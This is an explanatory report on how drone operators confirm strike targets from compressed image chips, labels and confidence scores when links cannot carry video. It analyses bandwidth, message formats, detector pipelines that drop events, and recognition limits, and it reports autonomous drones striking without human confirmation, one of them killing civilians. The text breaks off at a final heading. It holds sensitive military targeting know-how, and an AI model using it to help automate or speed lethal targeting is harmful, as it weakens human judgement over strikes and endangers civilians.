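# Confirming drone targets from image chips, labels and confidence scores instead of live video

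## Why drones send detection reports instead of live video

Most military drones carry a camera, and their operators usually work from live video, which needs a strong radio link. Where the link is weak or jammed, software on the drone can search the camera images and send a short detection report instead. The report contains a small cropped image of an object (an image chip), the software's label for it, a confidence score for the match, and a position and time. If a strike may follow, a person has to confirm the target by deciding from the report whether the label is correct and whether attacking the object is permitted.

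Live video lets the operator watch before deciding. If men climb out of a truck and someone comes out of a house to meet them, the operator can keep the camera on the truck for ten minutes, widen the view to take in the street, or follow the person who walks away. The operator will also notice if a bus pulls up behind the truck while the crew prepares the weapon. Often several people are watching. *CODE*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that most unmanned aircraft of its day were staffed by a dedicated pilot, a sensor operator and numerous analysts.

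### How the link gives out

Live video uses a lot of radio capacity. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Bandwidth-efficient Live Video Analytics for Drones via Edge Computing*, measured 10 megabits per second for one high-definition drone feed. A 4G cell covering a large rural area can receive 500 megabits per second in theory, so fifty drones would fill it. In a disaster or a war, the mast may be gone, and the balloon-borne substitute that Wang and colleagues mention carries about 10 megabits per second, enough for one drone.

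At long range, hills or the curve of the Earth can block the line of sight between a drone and its ground station. The signal then has to travel through a relay aircraft or a satellite, where many users share scarce capacity.

An enemy can also jam the drone by transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says Ukraine adopted machine vision because drones were losing the operator's signal before they reached their targets. This software stores the image of a target and keeps the drone pointed at it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 per cent for drones that depend on manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation, though Ukrainian forces expect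 the latter to strike within a reasonable radius and not at a chosen point on the target. These figures are a strong reason to finish an attack without using the radio at all.

Jamming is rarely total, however. A jammer covers only some frequencies, has a limited range and cannot run all the time, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War explains in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a translated France 24 investigation. Bradford Tousley, then head of the DARPA office that ran several drone programmes, told Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, that jamming would not be everywhere all the time and that commanders would still want "some low data rate" to keep a person involved. Detection reports suit these conditions, when the link is too slow for video but can still carry a picture and a few lines of text.

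Armed forces can also replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools as it flies. The cable gives off no signal to jam, so operators can keep live video to the end. These drones have risen from about a fifth of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70 per cent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But the cable's length limits their range, and Ukraine is now scaling up strikes on supply lines as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Live video at that range again depends on radio links that can be jammed.

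Human attention is also limited, so one person in charge of ten drones could not follow ten live videos even over a perfect link. The founder of the sensor company Overwatch Imaging told Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, that the US Navy collects far more data than it can look at and sometimes does not bother to collect data for that reason. A speaker on US Army drone swarms told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that AI on the sensor reduces the data that must be sent back to an analyst, which matters when communications are denied, intermittent or limited.

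### What arrives in place of the video

The onboard detector is the software that analyzes the drone's camera images. Wang and colleagues distinguish image classification, which sorts a whole picture into categories (such as "contains a car"), from object detection, which is harder because the software must also draw a box around each object. A detection report needs the box because it determines where to crop the frame. The resulting small picture of one object is called an image chip.

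The label is the category that the detector assigns to the object in the box, such as "truck", "tank" or "person". Some detectors choose from a fixed list, and others match the picture to a written description. A detector with a fixed list can't give a label outside it, so if the list includes trucks but not tractors, it may label a tractor as a truck or not detect it at all. The confidence score is the number attached to the label, such as 0.87. Nothing guarantees that 87 out of 100 labels with that score are right, though an operator may well read the score as a probability.

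Every detector misses some real objects and raises some false alarms, which are detections where no object of interest exists. An operator who works only from detection reports can see and reject the false alarms, but never sees the objects the detector missed.

The drone also has to lift the computer that runs the detector. Wang and colleagues timed several detectors in 2018. One of the most accurate took less than half a second per image on a server, but about ten seconds on one drone-sized computer and thirteen on another, and it ran out of memory on a third. Lighter detectors ran far faster on the same drone-sized computers but were somewhat less accurate. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but a small drone still cannot carry server hardware.

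### The four questions

Whatever evidence arrives, target confirmation has to answer four questions.

*What is the object?* The label proposes an answer and the image chip gives the operator something to check it against.

Correctly naming an object does not settle whether it is a military target. The same model of truck can carry shells or flour. A tank may be a burnt-out wreck or a decoy, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The evidence is often what people around the object are doing, or what the operator already knows about the place.

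The person confirming a target also needs to know who else is close enough for the attack to hurt them, including people inside buildings, whom no camera shows. A chip cropped tightly around a vehicle can cut off a person standing three metres away.

A still image shows one instant and may be out of date by the time a weapon arrives. The drone has to process and send the image, the operator has to review it and decide, and the weapon has to fly to the spot. A parked vehicle may still be there, but with different people beside it.

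Live video bears on all four, although it settles none of them for certain. The label bears directly only on what the object is.

### The clipping service of 1996

Engineers faced the problem of sending large images over slow links well before small drones were common. Chaney, Van Allen and Dudgeon (1996), in *Reduction of communication requirements for wide-area surveillance systems*, studied Tier II+, a planned US surveillance drone that later became the Global Hawk. Its synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along the flight path, would cover more than 1.5 square kilometres every second at a resolution of one metre. When the drone was beyond line of sight, the radar data had to pass through a satellite link of 1.5 megabits per second, because a faster link available worldwide would have cost too much.

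The link could carry less than half a bit per pixel. An ordinary grey-scale image uses eight bits per pixel, so compression would have had to shrink the images more than sixteenfold. Conventional methods could not do that and still keep the images good enough for the ground station to process.

Chaney and colleagues proposed a "clipping service." Software on the aircraft would first search a coarse version of the radar picture for likely targets, then compute a fine image only at those places, which would save both processing and radio capacity. The aircraft would send those places at the finest resolution the radar could achieve and the rest of the picture at reduced resolution. Using the planned aircraft's parameters, they calculated that the imagery would then fit within the radio link's capacity.

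The design would therefore have given an analyst a sharp patch and a coarser picture of the ground around it. The analyst could also have looked over areas where the software had flagged nothing, with some chance of catching a large object it had missed. The background could help with surrounding roads and buildings, which an image chip sent alone leaves out. It could hardly help with civilians on foot, because a radar picture with one-metre resolution is a poor way to find a person even before it is coarsened.

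Later designs differed in how much of the scene they sent to the operator. In SPIE's *Improved aerial surveillance using onboard image processing*, Lockheed Martin engineers described a sharper camera for the Desert Hawk III, a small hand-launched drone whose downlink could not carry the sharper pictures. Onboard software would search the high-resolution images and mark regions of interest on the standard video that the operator still received. A project called Compact Aerial Video Exploitation was meant to send less of the scene. According to Mobility Engineering's *Eyes In The Sky*, its developers wanted to track targets on board and send only narrow-bandwidth imagery of them, which is close to a stream of image chips.

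### What armed forces are known to do

There is little public evidence that any armed force routinely approves strikes from image chips. The fullest description of the practice comes from DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a research programme that has ended. CODE aimed to put a group of drones under one mission supervisor, who would approve or reject the actions the drones recommended.

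Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, reviewed the public documents for DARPA's CODE program. Developers had to assume they could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander. That is 1/200 of the data rate of the video feed that Wang and colleagues measured, but Scharre estimated it was enough for a fuzzy snapshot every two or three seconds. DARPA also asked developers for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset" to support the commander's judgement. "Chipset" here almost certainly means a set of image chips.

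A demonstration video from May 2016 shows how this might look. The operator draws a box on a map and sends a group of drones to search it. As they find suspected targets, the operator clicks to confirm each classification, but this does not yet release a weapon. A few seconds later, a tone sounds and a strike plan appears for an SA-12 surface-to-air missile system, with 90 per cent confidence and a photograph. A diagram beneath the photograph marks the area that the explosion might damage, with a hospital just outside it, and the operator clicks "Yes".

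This is more than a detection report. The photograph and label help the supervisor identify the object, and an air-defence missile system is plainly military if the label is right. The diagram helps show who else might be harmed. But although it marks a hospital, it does not show how many people are in the street that day, and Scharre's description of the screen does not indicate the photograph's age. According to DARPA's text *Enabling Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (Design World, 2015), the supervisor can also ask for more data before deciding, which the clip does not show. In another CODE video that Scharre describes, a target appears unexpectedly and the aircraft attack it without asking for further permission, while the human commander only supervises. The programme finished with flight tests and a handover to the US Navy (DARPA, 2019). CODE is therefore evidence of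 a design and its trials, but it does not establish that a unit in service works this way.

The nearest public case of an actual strike after a person had looked at a still image is a cruise missile test off California. In Warrior Maven's *Tomahawk Uses On Board Camera for Target*, a Raytheon manager says that a Tomahawk photographed a set point on an island, sent the picture to controllers in Bahrain and circled while they looked at it. In this account, the controllers judged that a target was there and sent back its coordinates, and the missile attacked. Raytheon called the technique operational. But Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk*, which appears to cover the same test, describes the picture as simulated battle damage imagery, and NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), the US Navy's own description, mentions the camera only as a source of battle damage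 information. The claim that the picture was used to confirm a target therefore rests on the manufacturer's account. In that account, the controllers found the target in the photograph themselves, so the case offers no evidence on how people handle a machine's label.

More recent American programmes use similar methods, but it is unclear whether their drones send detection reports instead of live video. The U.S. Army's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* describes an experiment in which two small infrared-equipped drones had to "detect, identify, locate, and report" a threat, and a third carried out the strike. "Report" could mean sending coordinates, an image chip or both. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Tests SlingWorks Launched Effects System to Accelerate Battlefield Strikes* covers a 2026 test in which recognition software detected and classified possible targets at long range. Space Daily's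 *AI powers novel ISR capability for operations in denied communications environments* describes a reconnaissance test by the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin, in which a pod on an F-16 found a target and captured an image to confirm it during a simulated loss of communications.

Public accounts from Ukraine don't describe detection reports in daily use, though it seems the most likely place to find them. In the Defence Ministry's account, which Euromaidan Press reported in June 2026, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where onboard systems analyse the video, mark a recognised target and steer the final dive. The ministry doesn't mention sending a still back to a person for approval. The Hornet, a $6,000 strike drone with a range of more than 100 kilometres, can recognise and select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to the pilot, Barros told France 24.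 It remains unclear how large a part the software plays in the decision; the manufacturer would not comment and the Ukrainian army did not reply. *Знайшов* ("Found it"), Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes praise for software that puts a square on a target a kilometre away, possibly before the operator has seen it.

Other accounts from 2026 describe drones attacking without human confirmation. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) covers a test in which a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target inside an area a person had drawn on a map. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian Molniya drone that selected its own target killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. A Ukrainian drone developer claims that ten drones cut their links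 and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unproven, but notes that drones without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine.

Manufacturers describe their systems more openly. Overwatch Imaging advertises software that sits between the sensor and the operator's workstation and alerts the crew "when there's something to see", as its founder told Burgess. Mercury Systems' *Manned-Unmanned Teaming* promises low false alarm rates and says its drones send the most critical information first. These are sales claims about sorting information. Much less also depends on an alert that prompts a crew to check its own working sensor than on an image chip that someone uses to approve an attack.

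Secrecy probably explains part of the gap, since few units would publish what their operators see before a strike. Missing records may explain more of it. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds for checking later whether an attack was lawful. A saved detection report would at least preserve the picture and label that the operator approved.

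## What the drone sends and what it leaves unsent

The drone processes its camera footage in several steps before it sends a detection report. Software detects objects in some of the frames, links repeated detections of the same object into a track, filters out tracks that look doubtful or unimportant, and chooses which of the rest to report. It then crops and compresses a picture of each chosen object and transmits the report. Designs differ in the order of these steps, and some skip one, but each step discards material that the operator will never receive.

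*What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes what one system's software discards, which developers rarely publish. The system is meant for aircraft whose radio link cannot carry video. An operator describes in words what to look for, and the software issues a report when a tracked object matches the description well enough. Venkat and Anjali, whose company Numberz.ai paid for the work, used aerial recordings of small events staged in a car park. For one flight, they traced how far each event got through the software before it dropped out.

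### From frames to tracks

The system starts losing information before the detector runs. The recording of that flight lasts 211 seconds and, at a nominal 30 frames per second, holds about 6,300 frames. The software decoded half of them and corrected for the aircraft's movement, so that a parked car would stay in the same place on its map of the scene. The detector then ran five times a second, on 1,054 frames, but still took 91 per cent of the processing time. This is often enough for a truck on an open road, but a person crossing a gap between two walls might be in view for only two or three passes.

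The detector also worked on a smaller image than the camera took, 512 pixels wide instead of 1,280. If the software shrank the whole frame to fit, a person 15 pixels tall in the original would have been only 6 pixels tall in the detector's input.

Many military systems detect targets in two stages. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a "prescreener" that picks out anything unusual in the image and a classifier that examines only those places, so an object the prescreener misses never reaches the classifier. The classifier rejects clutter, meaning harmless things that resemble targets, such as a hot patch of ground in an infrared picture. It can also assign a category to what remains.

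The detector's settings also remove objects from what the drone sends. stanag4609's *Add AI detections as VMTI*, a tutorial for a software library that handles military video, runs a small off-the-shelf detector on a sample clip with a confidence threshold of 0.35, so an object that scores 0.34 is dropped. The tutorial also keeps only cars, motorcycles, buses and trucks, so a pedestrian would produce no detection however clear the picture. The run still gave 1,155 detections in 488 frames, because a detector finds the same vehicles in many frames.

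Tracking software links those repeated detections into one track per object, a record of where it has been. *OGC Testbed-16 Full Motion Video to Moving Features Engineering Report* (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021) explains one common method. The software estimates an object's speed and direction, predicts where it will be next, and searches within a set radius of that spot for a new detection. If it finds none, it keeps the track open for a while in case the object has gone behind a tree, then closes it. A wide radius makes it easier to keep following a car that brakes or turns, but it can also join one vehicle's track to another's. A report sent after that error would pair one car's picture with another car's movements.

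Video glitches can produce false detections, which tend to form tracks only a few detections long. Deleting all short tracks removes them, but it also removes the track of someone who steps out of a doorway and goes straight back in. Beaufays and colleagues warn that an outlier is not necessarily a false detection.

### Choosing what to report

A drone looking for tanks on an empty plain could report every track it has. Over a town it has to choose, and Venkat and Anjali's software does so by looking for what is unusual. It divides the scene into a grid and counts how often tracked objects occupy each cell. Every track then gets a place score:

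place score = 1 − (v / v_max)^0.35

Here v is the number of visits to the track's cell and v_max the number for the busiest cell. A track in the busiest cell scores 0, and one in a cell with no visits scores 1. Only tracks that score above 0.55 go any further, which by the formula means those in cells with less than about a tenth of the busiest cell's visits. The software also measures unusual speed and unusually long stops, but neither can get a track past this threshold.

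When a track passes, a second AI model compares its picture with the operator's written description and returns a similarity between 0 and 1. On the 211-second flight, the software made this comparison 12 times and skipped it 1,431 times. In 1,374 of those cases, the track had not changed since the last comparison. In the other 57, the software had already rejected the track because the evidence against it was so strong. An early bad match can therefore prevent a second comparison from a better angle.

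The software needs more than one good match to send a report. It computes a combined score, weighting the similarity at three quarters and the place score at one quarter. At every detector pass it subtracts 0.5 from the combined score, multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to a running total, which also decays by 1.5 per cent a second. It sends a report when the total reaches 3.807. A track with a place score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.6 has a combined score of 0.625, so each pass adds 0.375 and the total passes 3.807 after eleven passes, a little over two seconds. If the similarity is 0.4 instead, the combined score is 0.475, so the total falls and the software sends no report.

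Those eleven passes would not come from eleven separate comparisons, because the software keeps adding its latest similarity to the total until it makes a new comparison. On this flight, it made 12 comparisons and 1,443 additions, about 120 additions per comparison. Venkat and Anjali point out that if the detector ran half as often, the total would take roughly twice as long to reach the threshold, even with the same footage and the same single answer. The report includes this total, and an operator could easily think a high value meant that the software had checked the object many times.

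Other designs select parts of the frame to send instead of objects. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments*, divided each frame into 64 squares and sent between 5 and 85 per cent of them. The ground station first received four whole frames, identified which squares mattered for following one object, such as a truck, and sent the drone instructions on which to transmit from then on. With half the squares, detection of the object reached an F1 score of 98 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when squares were chosen at random. F1 combines recall with the share of detections that are correct.

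That is a large gain for tracking the truck. But the score measures only how well the truck is tracked, and the method can drop any square irrelevant to that, including one that a bus has just driven into. The ground station also fills the gaps with interpolated estimates, which make the picture smoother and easier to look at. An operator might mistake the estimated areas for ground the camera had just filmed.

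### The picture in the report

After choosing an object, the software cuts the box around it out of the frame and compresses the cropped image, so the operator may see a poorer image than the detector did. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the machine and the human viewer generally receive the sensor's data by different routes. The machine might get 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel (16,384 levels of brightness), while the person watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits (256 levels).

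Disagreements between the operator and the detector are hard to settle. If the label is "tank" but the chip shows a grey smudge, the operator can't tell from the chip whether the detector made a mistake or used detail that the drone didn't send.

### The fields of a message

NATO countries have a common format for describing detections, called ST 0903. It comes from the Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB), which develops video standards for the US Defense Department, US intelligence agencies and NATO. The standard covers "video moving target indicators", which Beaufays and colleagues describe as reports of objects that appear to be moving in a video frame, plus any other information the detector can add. The October 2021 edition covers AI labels as well as detections and tracks, according to *Standards baseline*, a list of the documents that the software library stanag4609 follows.

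These messages usually travel alongside video, so that a ground station can draw boxes over the moving picture. The fields would make sense without the video too, and between them they cover everything in a detection report. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a list from a maker of video software, includes these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time stamp and frame number | When the camera took the frame, and which frame it was |
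| Detected and reported counts | How many objects the detector found, and how many the message describes |
| Bounding box | The pixel positions of two opposite corners |
| Location | Latitude, longitude and height |
| Object class | The label, with a reference to the list of categories it comes from |
| Confidence | A score for the detection, with further scores for the track and the label |
| Track | Start and end times, past positions, velocity and acceleration |
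| Image chip | A picture inside the message, or a link to one |

A message need not include all of these fields. Beaufays and colleagues say that class and confidence are only sometimes present. Venkat and Anjali's software sends the part of the operator's request that triggered the report, the evidence total, how long the object has stayed put, its bounding box, a small image chip, and a code that links the report to the previous one so that nobody can alter the record undetected.

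Having three places for a confidence score is likely to cause confusion. The score can be high for there being an object, lower for it being the same object as a second ago, and quite low for it being a truck. If the operator's screen shows only one number, someone has chosen which of the three to display.

The label may also change during a track. Automatic classification can label the same object a car and then a boat, although Beaufays and colleagues remark that a car is unlikely to turn into a boat. In a long series of messages, such a change would be a useful warning that the detector is unreliable on that object. A single report gives only one label from one moment, so the operator cannot tell whether the label was different two seconds earlier.

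Track history comes closer than any other field to replacing live video. Four timestamped positions take up very little space in a message and can show that a vehicle came from the direction of a depot or has circled a block, but they cannot show who got in or out. ImpleoTV's *Getting started with MISB 0903* includes a sample message with a four-point track.

The counts of detected and reported targets reveal more about what is missing than any other field. ImpleoTV's *VMTI_Packet Class Reference* defines the reported number as what remains after culling, for example where bandwidth limits how many targets the drone can send. In one of ImpleoTV's sample messages, the detector has found 28 objects and the message describes one. An operator who received it would know that there were 27 more, but not what they were or where. They could be parked cars on the other side of town or people standing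 round the target. Neither count includes objects the detector missed.

The drone can include the picture in the message or send only a link to it. A link takes few bits, but the operator then has to fetch the picture before checking the label. If the picture is still on the drone, it has to cross the same weak radio connection.

### Bits and seconds

Venkat and Anjali's one report from the 211-second flight, with its chip, came to 23,520 bits, just under three kilobytes. The video it came from ran at 7.71 megabits per second. On a link of 9,600 bits per second, about the speed of an old fax machine, the report takes

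23,520 ÷ 9,600 = 2.45 seconds

and a single second of the video takes

7,710,000 ÷ 9,600 = 803 seconds,

or more than 13 minutes. The table adds a faster link of 50,000 bits per second, the limit that DARPA set for its CODE drones, and two other kinds of message. The times are minimums, since a real radio also spends capacity on error correction and on repeating what got lost.

| Message | Bits | At 9,600 bit/s | At 50,000 bit/s |
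|---|---|---|---|
| Two detections without a picture | 3,432 | 0.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| One report with an image chip | 23,520 | 2.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One second of video at 0.8 Mbit/s | 800,000 | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |
| One second of video at 7.71 Mbit/s | 7,710,000 | 803 seconds | 154 seconds |

In the stanag4609 tutorial, a message with two detections and no picture took 429 bytes. It uses a different format from Venkat and Anjali's, so the comparison is rough, but the chip probably accounts for most of their report's size. Labels and positions take few bytes, so when a link gets worse, the obvious thing to shrink or leave out is the picture that allows a person to check them. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that bandwidth and the mission already limit how much of a target report can be sent. It mentions one popular format, Cursor on Target, which is organised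 around what, when and where.

Chips use less capacity than video only when the drone sends few of them. The load in one person-detection study, sixteen chips per frame at two frames a second, needs about 2.46 megabits per second, three times the 0.8 megabits per second of a compressed video stream in another experiment. Each chip in that study takes about 77,000 bits, and at that size video uses less capacity once the drone sends more than about ten chips a second.

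Much of the saving from video compression comes from the similarity between neighbouring frames, which separate still pictures cannot exploit. Crops of people standing close together may also overlap, so the drone sends the same patch of ground several times. Video also shows the ground between the people. The case for chips is therefore weakest in a crowded street, where the operator most needs to know who is nearby. A link of 9,600 bits per second could carry neither the sixteen crops nor the video, so the software would have to leave out most of the people.

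### Why the emptiest flight had the best compression

On the 211-second flight, with four staged events, Venkat and Anjali's software issued 38,736 bits in total, made up of one report and a series of "heartbeats", short messages that show the radio is still working. The video file was 41,977 times as large.

On another flight, with no staged events, the software sent 16 heartbeats and no reports in 302 seconds. These totaled 22,240 bits, a 155,830-fold reduction. Venkat and Anjali call this ratio, the largest in the study, the least informative because it mostly measures how little happened during the flight.

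The figures support that explanation, although the video bitrate also differed between the flights. The larger ratio is 3.7 times the smaller. A factor of about 1.5 comes from the video, which happened to run at 11.47 megabits per second on the uneventful flight and 7.71 on the other. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the software issuing less data on the uneventful flight, 74 bits per second compared with 184.

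Missing a target raises the reduction ratio just as much as having no target to find. The single report made up 23,520 of the 38,736 bits sent on the eventful flight. If the software had missed that event too and sent only the heartbeats, the reduction would have risen from about 42,000 times to about 107,000 times.

The size of the reduction also depends on the video used for comparison. Venkat and Anjali compared their messages with the video file as they received it, and did not measure how much a modern encoder could have shrunk that file. Compared with a stream of 0.8 megabits per second, the same messages from the eventful flight would show a reduction of about 4,400 times, which is still large but a tenth of the published figure.

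### Three events that produced no report

The software reported only one of the four events, a silver sedan stopped on the street, 47.9 seconds into the event. Each of the other three events stopped at a different point.

One was a staged handover in which the pair never produced a track, so later stages had nothing to work on. The records don't show whether the detector missed the pair or the tracker failed to link the detections.

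A dark car at a driveway came much closer to being reported. It met the place test on 539 detector passes, almost as many as the sedan's 543, and the software compared it with the operator's description. But its evidence total peaked at 3.192, short of the required 3.807, so the operator received a full report on the sedan and nothing on the dark car. A line of text for each near miss would have added little to the message.

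The most instructive failure was the black pickup, which stood across the entrance to a driveway for the whole flight but had an average place score of only 0.129, far below 0.55. The score was low because each time the software processed the pickup's track, it added a visit to the count for the cell where the pickup stood. Over the flight, that count reached roughly two thirds of the busiest cell's, so the software treated a vehicle there as normal. It never compared the pickup with the operator's description.

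Engineers have known about this problem for decades from systems that separate moving objects from a fixed background. If a person lies still long enough, these systems treat them as part of the background. In target confirmation, a launcher that was already in place when the drone arrived could similarly look more normal with every minute of observation, while a delivery van that pulled up beside it would stand out.

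Loosening the test would not have helped. Venkat and Anjali recalculated the flight with a gate that also gave credit for unusual speed and long stops, and every event passed as often as before. The pickup's speed was zero, and it had raised the average stopping time in its own cell. They suggest remedies such as learning what is normal from footage believed to be clean and then freezing the result, carrying it over from earlier flights, or letting the operator mark areas where no vehicle should count as ordinary, but they had not built any of these.

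### One event in seven

Venkat and Anjali then had to withdraw their one success on this flight. The box a detector draws around a parked vehicle shifts slightly from frame to frame, and the tracker had counted some of that shifting as movement. It measured one parked pickup at 6.21 pixels per second. They corrected the measurement so that a box that merely grows on one side no longer counts as moving.

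Correcting the jitter unexpectedly cut the number of usable observations on the flight from 228 to 33. Only objects above a minimum speed are supposed to contribute to the software's model of what is normal, so that parked vehicles are left out. Jitter had been letting them in, which is probably how the black pickup distorted the counts. The software needs at least 120 observations before it will judge anything as unusual, so after the correction it reported none of the vehicles, including the silver sedan.

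With the corrected software, the four flights with staged events came out as follows:

| Flight | Staged events | Events reported | Enough observations to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0102 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0104 (the 211-second flight) | 4 | 0 | No |
| 0106 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0107 | 1 | 0 | No |

The software found 1 of the 7 events. Five of the seven happened on flights where it could not have reported any event, so the low total reflects the quiet car parks more than the software's ability to recognise an event. On the two flights where it was ready, it found one of two events. It raised no false alarms on any flight. These numbers are far too small to give a rate, and Venkat and Anjali do not offer one.

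The software did worse on artificial test clips, where it found none of six events and sent two wrong reports. But it ran with a crude substitute for the model that compares pictures with words, so the result doesn't show how well the complete system would perform.

The software did not always send the same reports when it was run again on the same video. In Venkat and Anjali's run on the 211-second recording, it made 12 comparisons and sent 1 report. When a university laboratory ran it on that recording to measure its power use, it made 28 comparisons and sent 3 reports. The declared settings were the same, and the records don't show why the results differed. The laboratory used a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer small enough for a small drone to carry. At best, the computer processed the video at 0.82 times the speed of filming, so it would have finished the 211-second flight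 about 46 seconds late, or about three minutes late in power-saving mode. On a real drone, the software would have to skip more frames or send reports about a scene that had already changed.

### What an operator cannot reject

An operator can reject a haystack labelled as a tank. But the drone sent no report of the black pickup, so the operator could not tell from the drone's reports whether the truck had been missed or the driveway was empty.

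Heartbeats show that the radio works, but they narrow this down only a little. Venkat and Anjali's software sent heartbeats throughout the two flights on which it was not ready to judge anything, and an operator would have taken them to mean that the scene was quiet. The software recorded that it was not ready in a file but did not transmit this, though a one-bit flag would have been enough. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the system's health and the quality of its input among the things a target report can cover. No flag would have revealed the handover pair, however, because the software had not detected it.

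Operators also can't work out the number of misses from experience. Suppose ten military vehicles stand in an area and a drone sends five reports, four of them correct. A good operator can tell from the chips that four of the five were right, but would need another source to learn that there were ten vehicles and the drone missed six. Recall figures from earlier tests help, but they can overstate a detector's performance. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers may excuse a system for missing targets that are mostly hidden, half outside the image or under camouflage netting, yet a crew that knows drones are overhead will try to hide under netting.

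If the drone doesn't report a tank, the attacker loses an opportunity. Leaving out a person next to a reported tank is more serious, because the operator may approve the strike believing nobody else is there. The tutorial detector that kept only road vehicles would produce this kind of report, with an accurate label and a good picture of a truck but no entry for the people beside it.

Operating experience may even lead to more missed targets. False alarms annoy operators, who can count them and complain. The simplest response is to raise the confidence threshold, so that the drone sends fewer false alarms and uses less radio capacity. Every figure the operator can see then improves, but the drone also detects more targets it never shows the operator. To find these misses, someone has to search the full recording after the flight. A reconnaissance drone can bring its recording back, but a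 one-way attack drone destroys it on impact.

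## What a person can recognise in a small compressed picture

The reports that reach the operator contain image chips that may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Armies studied what people can recognise in such poor images long before drones sent them, because designers of night sights needed to know how far away a soldier could tell a tank from a truck. The resulting rule of thumb, the Johnson criteria, still gives a quick estimate of how many pixels an operator needs. It works best for trained observers looking at military vehicles and is a poor guide to whether an operator can tell who is a civilian.

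### Detecting, recognising and identifying

In 1958, John Johnson published criteria for detecting, recognising and identifying military targets. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes how he showed observers targets through electronic viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely manage each task. Detection meant noticing that a military vehicle was there. Recognition meant naming its type, such as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier, and identification meant naming the model, such as an M-48 tank.

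Johnson then showed them a pattern of dark and light bars at the same distance and made the bars finer until the observers could only just tell them apart. One dark bar and the light bar next to it are a line pair, also called a cycle. He measured the detail each task takes by how many of these line pairs would fit across the target's smallest dimension. For a 50 per cent chance of success, observers needed about 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

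These terms mean less than they seem to. In *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) explain that an observer who mistakes a Soviet-designed T-72 for an American Sheridan still scores a correct recognition, because both are tanks. An operator who mistook a Sheridan for a T-72 could approve an attack on an allied crew.

The figure for detection is low partly because of how testers count detections. In the US Army's search experiments, observers scan a wide view and zoom in on anything interesting. They typically change the field of view three times before they find a target, even with a good camera and many targets present. When an observer confirms a target in the close-up, the testers credit the detection to the wide view. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs warn that such low criteria come with a high rate of false alarms. The observers could reject those false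 alarms by zooming in, but an operator looking at an image chip cannot zoom in for more detail.

### From line pairs to pixels

Half the answers being right is a low standard for approving an attack. Leachtenauer gives the curve that engineers use to work out other success rates:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

P is the probability of success, N is the number of line pairs across the target, and N50 is the number needed for a 50 per cent chance of success. When N is 1.75 times N50, the exponent E is 3.925, and 1.75 raised to that power is about 9. P is then 9/10, or 90 per cent, which agrees with Leachtenauer's figure. When N is half of N50, P is 11 per cent, so doubling a drone's distance from a vehicle can cut the chance of identifying the vehicle from 50 to 11 per cent.

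A camera needs at least two pixels to show a line pair, one for the dark bar and one for the light. For a vehicle that measures 2.3 metres across its smallest dimension, an operator needs 6.4 line pairs, or about 13 pixels, to identify it half the time. This requires a ground sample distance of 18 centimetres. Identifying it 90 per cent of the time takes 11.2 line pairs, or about 22 pixels, and a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres.

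The table repeats the calculation for a person seen from directly above, assuming 30 centimetres from chest to back, and for a mobile phone 7 centimetres wide. Johnson's numbers come from vehicles, so the last two rows are an extrapolation.

| Object and smallest dimension | Detect, 50% | Recognise, 50% | Identify, 50% | Identify, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2.3 m | 115 cm | 29 cm | 18 cm | 10 cm |
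| Person from above, 0.3 m | 15 cm | 3.8 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.3 cm |
| Mobile phone, 7 cm | 3.5 cm | 0.9 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.3 cm |

A camera image 1,280 pixels wide could cover a strip of ground about 130 metres across at the 90 per cent figure for the vehicle, but only 4 metres across at the figure for the phone. A drone camera that covers a whole street therefore cannot show what someone is holding unless it zooms in and loses its view of the rest of the street.

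### How far to trust the numbers

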